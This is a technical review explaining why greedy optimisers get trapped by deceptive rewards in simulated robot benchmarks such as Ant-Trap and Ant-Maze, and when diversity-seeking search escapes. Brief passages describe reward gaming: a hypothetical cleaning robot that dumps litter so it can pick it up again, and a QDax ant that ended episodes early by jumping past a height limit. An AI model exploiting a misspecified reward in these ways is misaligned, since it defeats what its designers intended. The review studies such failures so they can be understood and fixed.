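# Deceptive rewards in continuous control: why greedy policy optimisers get trapped and when diversity-seeking search escapes

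## What makes a reward deceptive

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to behave by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In continuous control tasks, the program's outputs vary smoothly, like the torques at a robot's joints. A reward is deceptive when the small changes in behaviour that raise it lead away from the behaviours that would earn the most. A learning method that accepts only improvements can then get stuck on a mediocre behaviour, however long it runs.

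Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an example of a deceptive reward that later work adapted for other robots. They placed a small three-sided enclosure a short distance in front of a simulated humanoid and rewarded the robot for the distance it travelled straight ahead. The reward rises with each step forward until the robot reaches the back wall, where no small change to its walk earns more. Reaching the open ground beyond the enclosure would earn much more, but the robot would first have to step sideways, which earns nothing. A plain reward-following method left the robot in the enclosure in every run.

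*Assessing Quality-Diversity Neuro-Evolution Algorithms Performance in Hard Exploration Problems* (Chalumeau, Flajolet and colleagues, 2022) describes Ant-Trap, a four-legged relative of this task where the reward is mostly forward speed. At each time step, the ant's sensors supply a *state*, which consists of its joint angles and speeds and the contact forces on its body. The *policy*, a neural network with parameters θ, turns the state into an *action*, which is one torque per joint. The simulator then produces the next state and a *reward*, which is forward speed with a penalty for effort and a bonus for survival. An *episode* is one run from the starting position to the end, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards, which papers on evolutionary methods call fitness. Training searches for the θ with the highest expected return, F(θ). A *local optimum* is a θ that no small change can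 improve, even though some distant θ may score far better. An example is a policy that leaves the ant pressed against the back of the trap.

### Deceptive, sparse and misspecified rewards

Segal and Sipper (2022), in *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution*, illustrate deception with someone who wants to reach the hundredth floor: taking the stairs brings immediate progress, while waiting for the lift brings none. They also built a maze to separate deceptive rewards from sparse ones, with an obstacle that forms a pocket between the start and the exit. In the deceptive version, each step incurs a penalty equal to the straight-line distance to the exit, and reaching the exit earns 10,000 points. The robot initially minimises its penalty by heading straight into the pocket, and the penalty grows with every step it takes to back out. In the sparse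 version, each step loses one point wherever the robot is, so the reward neither draws it into the pocket nor guides it out. Every episode without an escape scores −500, however near the robot came to the exit and even if one small mutation to its policy would have got it there.

In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) distinguish spatial sparsity, where few actions earn much, from temporal sparsity, where the reward arrives only after a long sequence of actions. They solved a small mathematical model in which an agent chooses a series of velocities and is rewarded for ending near a target. When the agent starts a large distance d from the target, learning time grows roughly as exp(βd²/2)/d², where β is larger for smaller targets. With β equal to 1, starting four units away instead of three makes learning about nineteen times slower.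 The number of time steps had little effect. Delayed reward only added a later phase in which the agent, already hitting the target, straightened its path.

In that model, the reward gradient is very faint far from the target but still points towards it, so the learner eventually reaches it, whereas the gradient in the enclosure is strong and points at a wall. The distinction between sparse and deceptive rewards is less firm than this suggests, however. Vastola and Rajan's formula for the learning time ignores the penalty for effort. When that penalty is included, their equations have a second resting point for distant targets, close to not moving at all, so even a purely sparse task has a small trap.

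A reward can also be both sparse and deceptive. Feiden and Garcke (2023), in *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, scored a maze runner once, at the end of the episode, by its remaining straight-line distance to the goal. This reward is temporally sparse, and every dead end near the goal is a local optimum. Engineers often create deceptive rewards while trying to fix sparse ones. They usually add intermediate rewards for apparent progress ("reward shaping"), but *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that these may introduce artificial local optima. Rewarding a maze runner for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal is an example.

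A misspecified reward differs from a deceptive one because its highest return comes from a behaviour the designer did not want. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each piece of litter it picks up. It might score highest by emptying the bin onto the floor and picking the litter up again, and a better optimiser would only find this behaviour sooner. In Ant-Trap, the highest return comes from getting round the trap and running, which is what the designers wanted. A better optimiser would solve the task, so the fault there lies in the search.

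### Two ways of following the reward

Most experiments on these tasks use one of two families of greedy optimisers, methods that change the policy only in directions that immediately raise the estimated return.

Policy gradient methods learn from the individual steps of an episode. *Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Pierrot, Flajolet and colleagues, 2020) describes a form in which a second neural network, the critic, takes a state and an action and predicts the return that follows. Training fits the critic to recorded steps, then adjusts θ so that the policy chooses an action with a higher predicted return in each recorded state. TD3, a standard method of this kind, trains two critics and uses the lower prediction, because a single critic tends to overestimate. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), another such method, trains a policy that picks actions partly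 at random and adds a bonus for keeping them varied.

An evolution strategy (ES) disregards the individual steps. It makes n copies of the policy, adds random noise σε to the parameters of each copy, runs every copy for a whole episode and records its return f. It then moves θ in the direction

(1/nσ) · Σ f(θ + σεᵢ) · εᵢ

which is a sum of the noise vectors, each weighted by the return it produced. (In practice Conti and colleagues first replace the returns by their ranks, so that the scale of the reward does not matter.) Noise that helped pulls θ towards itself. The method needs a great many episodes for each update, but the episodes can run in parallel on hundreds of processors, and this often makes it quick by the clock.

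TD3 and SAC explore by varying the actions, while ES varies the parameters, which changes how the robot moves for an entire episode. The evidence suggests that neither kind of variation reliably gets a robot out of a trap. *Efficient Exploration using Model-Based Quality-Diversity with Gradients* (2022) reports that SAC, TD3 and ES all got stuck in Ant-Trap and in a large maze for the same robot. Feiden and Garcke generated 100 mazes with dead ends, and SAC finished with a working policy in about 16% of them and ES in about 18%.

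Part of the reason is where the training data come from. In supervised learning, the data are fixed in advance, so a network that mislabels a photograph of a heron will be trained on the same photograph again, with the correct label, on the next pass. A reinforcement learner has only the data that its own behaviour generates, as Conti and colleagues point out, and if it greedily repeats whatever earns the most reward, it may never record an episode of the better strategy. The robot in the enclosure keeps collecting data from inside it, so its critic may become very accurate about the back wall and still have no data on the ground beyond it. Conti and colleagues add that researchers do not generally regard local optima as a problem when they train deep networks on fixed data, so experience from supervised learning is a poor guide here.

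### Where the term comes from

The term "deceptive" is older than deep reinforcement learning and comes from work on genetic algorithms, which evolve strings of bits by copying the better strings, mutating them and recombining their parts. Theorists in the 1980s thought of such an algorithm as comparing groups of strings, for instance all those that begin with 0 against all those that begin with 1, and favouring the group with the higher average. According to *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* (Forrest and Mitchell, 1993), Bethke's 1980 dissertation constructed functions whose group averages mislead the algorithm, and Goldberg later called these functions "deceptive". Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms and Walsh Functions* extended the analysis to cover the disruption that mutation and recombination cause.

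*Polynomials, Basis Sets, and Deceptiveness in Genetic Algorithms* (Liepins and Vose, 1991) gives a family of such functions, the smallest of which scores strings of three bits. The string 000 scores 5/6, any string with a single 1 scores 1/3, any string with two 1s scores 0, and 111 scores 1. The four strings that begin with 0 average 3/8, and the four that begin with 1 average 1/3. The averages are the same for the other two positions, so 0 looks better than 1 at every position, even though the best string is 111.

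Liepins and Vose found it striking that a fixed rule for rewriting the strings turns this function into one they call fully easy. The new code keeps all eight scores but puts the string worth 5/6 one flip away from the string worth 1, instead of three. Forrest and Mitchell concluded that deception is strictly a property of a problem's representation, not of the problem itself. They also objected to treating "deceptive" as a synonym for "hard". They examined a set of functions on which a genetic algorithm did badly and simple hill-climbing did better, and traced the algorithm's poor performance mainly to causes other than deception. By their account, the field still had no generally accepted definition of deception.

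The term reached robotics through Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), they applied it to objective functions in machine learning generally, and in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), to simulated robots that navigate mazes and walk on two legs. They illustrated it with the woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to start by pushing them together to escape. Lehman and Stanley argued that an objective function need not reward the *stepping stones*, the modest intermediate solutions from which a much better one is within reach. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2013), Woolley and Stanley made the stronger claim that objectives often penalise these intermediates because they do not resemble the goal. A sideways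 step in front of the enclosure is one such stepping stone.

The robotics sense of "deceptive" is still in use. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) tests its method on deceptive mazes, where the objective is distance to the target.

### Deceptive for which method, and from where

Lehman and Stanley's 2011 paper defines a deceptive problem as one where a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. This definition is practical, but using it to explain why a method failed would be circular, because it defines deception by failure. The narrower definition, that local improvements lead away from the best policies, is not circular, but it doesn't specify what counts as local or which starting policy the improvements are measured from.

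The three-bit function shows the effect of the starting point. A hill-climber that always makes the best single flip ends at 000 if it starts there or at any string with a single 1. If it starts with two 1s, it reaches 111 in one move. Likewise, the reward for forward distance is a good guide for the humanoid if it starts on the far side of the enclosure. The dynamics matter too, because without the walls there would be no enclosure for the same reward to lead the humanoid into.

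On the humanoid task without an enclosure, Conti and colleagues found that plain ES scored higher than both novelty search, which ignores reward, and a fixed mixture of novelty and reward. They judged the task not deceptive, "at least for ES". That qualification seems justified, because *Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists a humanoid walking task among its deceptive ones. There, an agent trained with DDPG, an older policy gradient method with a critic, learned to collect reward by leaning forward at an angle that made it fall over. The comparison is loose, since Conti and colleagues had altered their task to reward distance in any direction and the experiments differed in many other ways. Still, one optimiser's failure is not enough to label a task deceptive for all optimisers.

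### Describing what a policy did

Return is a poor measure of a search's progress in these tasks. A humanoid that has moved round the corner of the enclosure may have a lower return than one stuck against the back wall. A method needs a record of behaviour separate from the return to identify the first humanoid's behaviour as useful.

That record is the *behaviour descriptor*, a short vector that summarises what a policy did in an episode. For the humanoid, Conti and colleagues used its final x and y position. Formally, a descriptor is a function from parameters θ to points in a behaviour space, together with a way of measuring distance in that space. Very different networks can map to the same point. If the descriptor is final position, two ants that stop at the same spot have the same descriptor, even if their gaits are different.

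The choice of what goes into the vector determines which differences a search can detect. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) includes an ant robot in a maze, which it describes as having a deceptive reward landscape. It uses two descriptors for the ant: its position in the maze, and the share of time that each of its four feet spends on the ground. A search for variety in foot contact would find many ways of walking, but they might all lead to the same dead end.

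## The benchmark tasks with built-in traps

Many experiments on deceptive rewards in continuous control use one of a few simulated tasks. In some, a robot starts in front of a box on otherwise open ground, and in the others it starts inside a walled maze. The behaviour descriptor is nearly always the robot's x and y position at the end of the episode. The rewards and scoring vary much more, even between tasks with almost the same name. A stuck humanoid scores 5.3 in one task and about 3,000 in another.

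### A box on open ground

The humanoid task that Conti and colleagues built runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The policy network takes as input 376 numbers that describe the robot's joints and motion, and outputs 17 motor commands. It has two hidden layers of 256 units and about 167,000 parameters. The standard humanoid task rewards standing and forward velocity, and penalises hard impacts with the ground and energy use. In the trap task, Conti and colleagues rewarded only the distance travelled forwards, so the return is essentially the first coordinate of the behaviour descriptor.

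*Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* (Colas, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) used a similar U-shaped wall in its Deceptive Humanoid task, but went back to a reward that accumulates at every step. The reward combines forward velocity with a penalty for joint torques, over at most 1,000 steps, and the episode ends early if the robot falls. The task needs very little navigation. As Colas and colleagues point out, a humanoid can score well just by walking at 45 degrees. At the same speed, this earns about 71% of the forward reward per step that walking straight ahead does, so it looks worse until the robot walking straight ahead reaches the wall.

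Katona, Franks and Walker (2021), in *Quality Evolvability ES*, moved the humanoid task to PyBullet, a free simulator, and added a Deceptive Ant. They kept the original 3-metre box for the humanoid and enlarged it to 4 metres for the ant, which is wider. Both robots earn reward for forward distance. The change of simulator matters because the policy receives only 44 numbers from PyBullet's humanoid, compared with 376 in the MuJoCo version. They found that a plain evolution strategy learned to walk reliably in MuJoCo but only in some PyBullet runs, even without a box, so a humanoid that does badly in their trap task may simply not have learned to walk.

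In Ant-Trap, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the trap stands directly in front of the four-legged ant. Pierrot and colleagues note that the task has more than one solution. The ant can pass the trap on either side and with different gaits, so a method that collects varied policies should find several good ones.

### Two mazes

In Point-Maze, the agent is a point with no robot body. It starts in the bottom right corner of a 2-by-2 square with two internal walls and has 200 steps to reach an exit at the top left. The policy reads the point's x and y position and changes each by at most 0.1 per step. The reward at each step is minus the straight-line distance to the exit, and the episode ends when the point comes within 0.05 of it. Chalumeau and colleagues gave the policy two hidden layers of 64 units. They acknowledge that a smaller network could learn the route, but they wanted a high-dimensional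 search space. Since the policy doesn't have to learn to walk, a method that fails here has most likely failed to explore.

Ant-Maze keeps this kind of reward and puts the ant in the maze. The ant starts at the bottom left of a 75-by-75 square and has to reach a goal area at the bottom right within 3,000 steps, three times the usual episode length for these robots. The straight line to the goal leads into a cul-de-sac. Colas and colleagues count two traps on the way, and the ant has to make several turns, so it must learn to steer as well as walk. Failures are therefore harder to interpret than in Point-Maze, because a low score could come from poor exploration, poor walking or both.

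The ant's policy takes 29 numbers as input in Ant-Maze and 113 in Ant-Trap, and outputs eight joint torques in both. Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the documentation for the current version of the standard robot, suggests why the inputs differ. The standard observation contains 13 positions and 14 velocities. Adding the ant's x and y coordinates, which the standard task omits by default, makes 29. Older versions also include six force components for each of 14 bodies, and those 84 numbers bring the total to 113.

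None of these inputs describes the layout of the walls. In Ant-Trap, the ant may be able to detect from the contact forces that it has hit something. Otherwise it can only learn, over many episodes, what to do at each position. The Farama Foundation warns that users of older ant versions have seen the contact forces stuck at zero with some releases of the simulator's Python interface. On such an installation, 84 of Ant-Trap's 113 inputs would carry no information.

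### Reading the scores

The table gives the score that indicates a trapped robot in each MuJoCo task and in Point-Maze. The values for Ant-Trap and Point-Maze are inferred from where unsuccessful methods ended up.

| Task | Inputs, outputs | What the score measures | Score when stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with enclosure (Conti and colleagues) | 376, 17 | Forward distance | 5.3 |
| Deceptive Humanoid (Colas and colleagues) | 376, 17 | Sum of rewards | About 3,000 |
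| Ant-Trap (Pierrot and colleagues) | 113, 8 | Sum of rewards | Roughly 950 to 1,170 |
| Ant-Maze (Pierrot and colleagues; Colas and colleagues) | 29, 8 | Minus the closest distance to the goal | −26 or −27 |
| Point-Maze (Pierrot and colleagues) | 2, 2 | Sum of rewards | −126 to −129 |

The two humanoid scores reflect much the same failure. The 5.3 is a distance, the median over ten runs in which the robot never got out of the enclosure. The 3,000 is a total reward over many steps, and it is probably so high because the standard humanoid reward includes a bonus for standing, which a robot can keep collecting while stuck against a wall. Katona and colleagues also report distances, but they average over the whole final population, whereas Conti and colleagues take the best policy from each run, so the two sets of distances are not directly comparable.

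Ant-Trap's scores are the easiest to misread. Chalumeau and colleagues do not give the size of the survival bonus. In the Farama Foundation's documentation, the default for the standard ant is one point per step while the robot is healthy, or 1,000 points over a full episode. Colas and colleagues report that a motionless ant scores around 1,000 in Ant-v2, the version from which Ant-Trap derives. It seems very likely that Ant-Trap kept this default, but this is an inference. It is consistent with the results of Pierrot and colleagues, who tested twelve methods and variants and found that ten finished between 949 and 1,173.

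If the other defaults also carried over, the rest of the score can be converted into distance. At each 0.05-second step, the ant receives a reward equal to its forward speed in metres per second, so each metre of progress is worth 20 points at any speed. An ant that scores 1,100 over a full episode has moved at least 5 metres forward, and one that scores 1,500 has moved at least 25. A 36% higher score therefore corresponds to five times the minimum distance.

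These distances are minimums because the reward also includes a penalty for torque. With the default settings, full torque at all eight joints subtracts 4 points per step, far more than the survival bonus. An ant that uses a lot of torque could therefore get well past the trap and still finish with about 1,000 points. Pierrot and colleagues describe one method that explored the area widely and still earned low returns. A stuck ant scores about 1,000, but a plot of final positions is needed to confirm that an ant with that score was stuck.

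In Ant-Maze, the published score is the highest reward the ant received at any single step, rather than the return. This reward is minus the ant's closest distance to the goal, so an ant that reaches the goal and then wanders off still gets the maximum score. Colas and colleagues put the trap at a score of −27, and some of the methods that Pierrot and colleagues tested stopped at −26. According to Chalumeau and colleagues, an ant that scores above −25 has been round all the walls. Pierrot and colleagues count the maze as solved above −10.

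A few methods scored around −60, much worse than the score for getting stuck in the trap. An ant's closest approach can't be farther from the goal than its starting point, so the start must be at least about 60 units away. Those ants probably made almost no progress towards the goal. An ant has to learn to walk before it can reach the cul-de-sac, so even the "stuck" score in this task reflects some learning.

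Point-Maze uses the full return. A point that spends all 200 steps at an average distance of 0.63 from the exit scores −126. A good policy scores higher because it gets closer to the exit and because reaching the exit ends the episode, which stops the penalties. The best scores are about −24.

### Bounded and open tasks

Outer walls limit where an Ant-Maze episode can end, so Colas and colleagues argue that a search for new final positions will eventually reach the goal even if it ignores reward. That could take a long time, because the maze is a 75-by-75 square and the ant must first learn to walk.

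On open ground, reaching new positions does not guarantee progress. A humanoid can end each episode a little farther to the left than the last, so that every final position is new but none earns more reward than the one before. Katona and colleagues, citing Lehman and Stanley's 2011 paper, describe the same problem in a maze that is open on one side, where evolution can produce robots that leave through the gap and reach increasingly varied positions without learning to navigate.

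Pierrot and colleagues partly closed off this escape in Ant-Trap by clipping the descriptor. Sideways position counts only within a band three times as wide as the trap. Chalumeau and colleagues give the limits as −8 to 8 sideways and 0 to 30 forwards. An ant that walks 20 units to the left gets the same sideways coordinate as one that stops 8 units to the left, so going farther adds no novelty. Clipping bounds the behaviour space even though the ground is open, which should make the task easier for novelty-seeking methods than an unclipped version.

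Whether walls help also depends on how well the descriptor matches the reward. In the mazes, the goal and the descriptor are both positions, so a search that covers the whole behaviour space must find the goal. Even here the match is imperfect. If two ants both finish at the goal, the slower one has a lower return, because it is penalised for every step it spends away from the goal.

In the trap tasks, only progress along the forward coordinate is rewarded. Sideways variety helps only for the few metres it takes to clear the box. The descriptor also omits effort, which is part of the return in Ant-Trap and Deceptive Humanoid. Pierrot and colleagues conclude that exploring the behaviour space is not enough to find a good Ant-Trap policy. The torque penalty supports this conclusion, since a policy can reach a distant spot very inefficiently.

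The original humanoid task comes closer to full alignment between novelty and reward, because it rewards only forward distance. A search that keeps finding new positions farther forward also raises the return. The task is hard for such a search because new positions are also available in many other directions.

### The QDax versions

Chalumeau and colleagues rewrote Point-Maze, Ant-Maze and Ant-Trap in JAX, a Python package that compiles numerical code to run on graphics processors (GPUs). They used the Brax simulator in place of MuJoCo for the ant, and released the tasks in QDax, an open-source library of quality-diversity methods. They measured the following speeds, in simulation steps per second:

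| Task | Original, one CPU | JAX, one CPU | JAX, one GPU, 1,000 copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Maze | 9,820 | 1,520,000 | 20,300,000 |
| Ant-Maze | 1,170 | 4,480 | 177,000 |
| Ant-Trap | 1,470 | 7,470 | 230,000 |

Pierrot and colleagues allowed 100 million steps for each ant task. At these speeds, simulating that many steps of Ant-Maze would take about 24 hours on one CPU with the original code and under 10 minutes on the GPU, a Tesla T4, not counting the time to train the networks. The speedup depends on running many episodes together. With a single copy of Ant-Maze, the GPU ran only 345 steps per second, slower than the original code on a CPU. The new versions are therefore most useful for evolutionary methods, which already evaluate many policies at once.

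The faster tasks differ from the originals. The maze in QDax runs from −5 to 40 along each axis, so it is 45 units across instead of 75. *Neuroevolution Is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues, 2022) used these versions with the goal at (35, 0), and reported the sum of the rewards in Ant-Maze instead of the closest approach. These sums run from about −7,600 to −11,000 and can't be compared with the −27 that marks the trap in the MuJoCo maze.

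The 1,000-point mark for Ant-Trap doesn't apply to the skill-discovery paper either. Chalumeau and colleagues define the reward as forward velocity minus energy consumption and mention no survival bonus. Several of their methods scored between 380 and 480. With a survival bonus of one point per step, an ant that lasted all 1,000 steps would normally score higher than that unless it wasted a great deal of energy.

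The maze in QDax also had an unintended solution. Each step lowers the return, so a policy can do better by ending the episode early, which happens when the ant's body rises above a height limit. According to a comment in the code, the ant "suicides" by jumping over that limit, and the developers raised it to prevent this. The maze was meant to test for a deceptive reward, but its reward was also misspecified in the sense of the previous section.

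QDax's documentation lists the trap and the maze for the ant only and describes the humanoid as not yet supported, so the library has no version of the task that Conti and colleagues introduced. The Farama Foundation's *Ant Maze*, in another library, uses the same kind of robot, but its mazes come from D4RL, a collection of datasets for training policies on recorded experience. A result on "Ant Maze" may therefore refer to a different layout, to which the score of −27 does not apply. Ant mazes with deceptive rewards are still in use, for example in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026).

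## Why greedy optimisers stay in the trap

A greedy optimiser estimates the gradient of the expected return F(θ) from episodes run with the current policy, earlier versions of it or slightly altered copies. If no episode gets round the trap, the higher return on the other side has no effect on the estimate. Policy gradients and evolution strategies share this weakness, but their chances of escaping differ because policy gradients usually vary the actions, while evolution strategies vary the policy's parameters.

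### The two gradients

The expected return is a sum over all possible episodes τ, in which each return R(τ) counts in proportion to the episode's probability P(τ). Only the probabilities depend on θ. Since the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P,

∇F(θ) = Σ P(τ) · R(τ) · ∇log P(τ)

The simulator's physics does not depend on θ, so log P(τ) changes only through the probabilities of the policy's own actions. An action also can't affect rewards that came before it. With these two facts, and with later rewards discounted, the expression reduces to the form in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019):

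∇F(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ ∇log π(a|s) · Q(s, a) ]

E is an average over the states s the current policy visits and the actions a it picks there. The term ∇log π(a|s) is the change to the parameters that makes action a more likely in state s. Q(s, a) is the return if the robot takes action a once and then follows its current policy. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and 1/(1 − γ) only rescales the result. A state the policy never visits has no weight in the average, however much reward the robot could get there.

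TD3's policies are deterministic, so TD3 uses a different expression, based on the slope of its critic:

Σ ∂π(s)/∂θ · ∂Q(s, a)/∂a, at a = π(s)

The sum runs over recorded states. The second factor is the change in action that the critic predicts will increase the return, and the first factor converts it into a change in the policy's parameters. Some of the recorded states come from older policies, but those policies followed the same reward towards the same wall. TD3 also uses the critic's slope only at the action the policy already takes. A much better action elsewhere has no influence on the update unless the critic's predicted return rises towards it from the current action.

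An evolution strategy climbs the average return of noisy copies of the policy, E[f(θ + σε)], where ε is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The same step with the logarithm applies. The log-probability density of a copy at θ + σε has gradient ε/σ with respect to θ, so

∇E[f(θ + σε)] = (1/σ) · E[ f(θ + σε) · ε ]

The ES update described earlier estimates this average from n copies. If every copy earns the same return, the exact gradient is zero because the noise vectors average to zero. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) classes both policy gradients and evolution strategies as local search over policies.

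### A walker with one parameter

As a hypothetical example, suppose a walker has a single parameter, its heading φ, which stays fixed for the whole episode. If φ is within 40 degrees of straight ahead, the walker ends up against the enclosure's back wall and its return is 5. Beyond 40 degrees, it misses the enclosure and its return is 40 cos φ, the forward displacement from a 40-metre walk. Just past 40 degrees, the return is 30.6, about six times the return in the trap.

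Inside the enclosure the return is flat, even at φ = 39 degrees, one degree from the exit. An ES can detect the exit only if the noise carries some of its copies past the edge. Starting from φ = 0, heading noise with a standard deviation of 5 degrees carries a given copy past the edge with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, so a search with 1,000 copies per update would need close to a trillion updates for one expected escape. With a standard deviation of 20 degrees, about 4.6% of the copies get out.

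Even then, the exact gradient at φ = 0 is zero, because copies that leave on the right and copies that leave on the left pull the heading equally hard in opposite directions. A real update, however, might by chance have 26 escapes on one side and 20 on the other, which turns the heading towards the side with more escapes. The imbalance then grows. At 10 degrees to the right, 6.7% of copies clear the near edge and 0.6% clear the far one.

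Wide noise becomes a disadvantage later in the search. A search that keeps its 20-degree noise settles at about 52 degrees instead of just past 40, because copies that land back over the edge score only 5. The return at 52 degrees is 24.6, a fifth less than the best available.

Noise in the individual actions is far weaker. If the walker's heading has an independent random error at each of 1,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, most of the errors cancel. Its average heading over the episode has a standard deviation of only about 0.6 degrees, so the edge is more than 60 standard deviations away.

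### More noise in a large network

More noise gets the one-parameter walker out of the trap because noise can change only its heading. The Ant-Trap policy that Pierrot and colleagues trained has two hidden layers of 256 units and about 97,000 parameters, none of which directly represents the heading. A typical noise vector has a length of about 311σ and mostly changes how the legs move relative to one another.

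Walking depends on precise coordination, so large parameter noise is likely to break the gait before it changes the route. Conti and colleagues raise this objection to methods that increase the noise when progress stalls. These methods assume that noisier parameters produce more varied behaviour, but Conti and colleagues say this is often untrue, because too much noise may only produce degenerate policies.

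When a policy is stuck in the enclosure, its perturbed copies that still walk to the back wall earn about the same reward, and those that fall over earn less. The ES update therefore moves the policy towards the noise that disturbed its gait least, which makes it walk into the wall more reliably.

### Varying the actions

Action noise can be correlated from one step to the next. In *Colored Noise in PPO*, Hollenstein, Martius and Piater (2023) tested noise that drifts slowly, so it pushes actions in the same direction for a while. White noise has no correlation between steps, pink noise has some, and red noise has more. A random walk driven by redder noise changes direction less often and travels farther.

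One study tested eight colours of action noise in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that gathers fresh data with the current policy before each round of updates and limits how far a round can change the policy. The study covered 16 tasks and eight numbers of parallel simulators, with 20 seeds for each combination of task, colour and simulator count, for a total of 20,480 training runs. A colour between white and pink was the best single choice overall.

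The most relevant results come from U-shaped mazes. Red noise worked best for a point that moves directly, with white noise significantly worse. For the four-legged ant, white noise was best and pink was significantly worse. Persistent noise pushes the point somewhere new, but it causes a persistent error in the ant's joint torques, which probably spoils the gait much as parameter noise does. These are not the mazes with deceptive rewards described earlier, so the results are evidence about noise and only indirect evidence about traps.

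More recent work suggests that noise colour affects how smoothly a robot moves more than whether it succeeds. *Fade to... Red?* (López and Cruz, 2026) compared 49 schedules that moved between white and red noise during training, on four sparse-reward tasks for a robot arm and a robot hand. The colour at the end of training made no difference to how fast the robots learned or how well they performed by the end, but fading towards red halved the jerkiness of their movements.

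Another approach is to reward the policy for being random, as SAC does with its bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the actions are. Randomness can help because, as *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) points out, an optimiser that doesn't sample many different combinations of state and action may converge to a poor policy. However, the bonus applies to the actions at each step, and an ant can vary its joint torques widely while it stays pressed against the same wall.

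Nishimori and Parmas (2026), in *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces*, distinguish two kinds of exploration. Stochastic exploration means keeping actions varied, while deep exploration means searching for sustained behaviour that reaches unvisited regions. Their method encourages stochastic exploration without an entropy bonus. It draws M actions in each state and scores the policy by the highest of the critic's M predictions, so a policy with a wider spread of actions has more chances of a high score. Actions stayed more varied than with M = 1, but performance was only comparable to SAC's.

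The accompanying theory suggests why such a method might not help in a trap. Nishimori and Parmas prove that, for a single fixed state, the gradient widens a narrow spread of actions whenever the predicted return has a nonzero slope at the average action. At a local optimum that slope is zero, so the guarantee does not cover a policy that has settled there. Nishimori and Parmas leave deep exploration to future work.

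### What theory says about slow and stuck gradients

Even without sampling noise, the gradient can be too small to be useful. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* analyses a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end, where one of four actions in each state leads towards the reward. If the policy picks that action with a probability below 1/4 in every state, the size of the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4) for long chains. With H = 1,000, this is below 10⁻¹¹⁹, although the policy falls short of the best return by at least 125. The second derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions do not help either.

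Gradient ascent does reach a near-optimal policy in this kind of problem if training episodes start in enough different states. The bound depends on how often the best policy visits each state compared with how often episodes start there. If every episode starts in the same place, as in the chain, that ratio can be infinite. A bonus that keeps every action's probability well above zero doesn't remove the need for varied starting states, even though the theorem's bonus penalises small probabilities more severely than entropy does. An equivalent remedy would be to start the humanoid beyond the enclosure in some episodes, but this requires knowing where to place it.

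Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show that varied starting states are not always enough. They constructed a chain-like problem with at most three actions per state, and gave the learner exact gradients, a uniform mix of starting states and a policy that initially picks all actions equally often. The number of updates can still be at least

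(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

where |S| is the number of states, η is the step size and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter.

This happens because delays compound along the chain. If one main state takes time T to learn, the main state two places later takes at least roughly T^1.5. Ignoring constants, if a main state takes 1,000 updates, the ones two, four and six places later would take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

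Both results assume a finite table of states with separate parameters for each, whereas updating a neural network changes its behaviour in many states at once. Li and colleagues also require small steps, γ above 0.96 and a large number of states. Their bound does not cover the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update and that they link to the practical success of PPO. With exact values, the number of updates this variant needs does not depend on the number of states. But exact values include the value of every action in states the agent has rarely or never reached, and a robot in the enclosure does not have that information. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* notes that methods which deliberately seek out poorly known states can solve the chain with a reasonable amount of data.

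With a tabular policy and varied starting states, a policy gradient method may be slow, but it eventually reaches the optimal policy. DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, show how it can get permanently stuck when the policy must act the same way in different states. Their example has two states, left and right. The penalty is 1 for each step spent staying on the left, 0 for staying on the right, and 2 for each crossing. The policy has one parameter, θ, which is the probability of choosing "right" in either state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8 and a 60% chance of starting on the left, the expected total penalty is 5.4 for always choosing left and 1.2 for always choosing right.

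Yet θ = 0 is a local optimum. Starting on the left, a policy that always stays incurs a total penalty of 5. If it chooses right once and then reverts to staying, it is penalised for two crossings and the total rises to 6.8. Choosing right twice in a row gives 5.84, three times gives 5.07, and four times gives 4.46, the first total below 5. But when θ is tiny, an episode with m choices of "right" has a probability of about θᵐ, so every term with m of 2 or more disappears from the gradient at θ = 0. The gradient there depends only on single departures from the current policy, which raise the penalty, and not on the longer ones that would lower it. Any search that starts with θ below about 0.32 returns to zero.

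Getting round the enclosure has the same structure. One sideways step followed by the usual forward walk still ends at the wall, and only a long series of sideways steps increases the reward. DeWeese and Qu's remedy is to pick one deterministic policy at random and follow it for k steps before picking again. They prove that the result approaches the best deterministic policy exponentially fast as k grows, provided the search can mix the allowed policies in any proportions. An ES similarly keeps each perturbation for a whole episode, so it can measure the return from a sustained detour if its noise is large enough to produce one.

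### A critic that ignores good data

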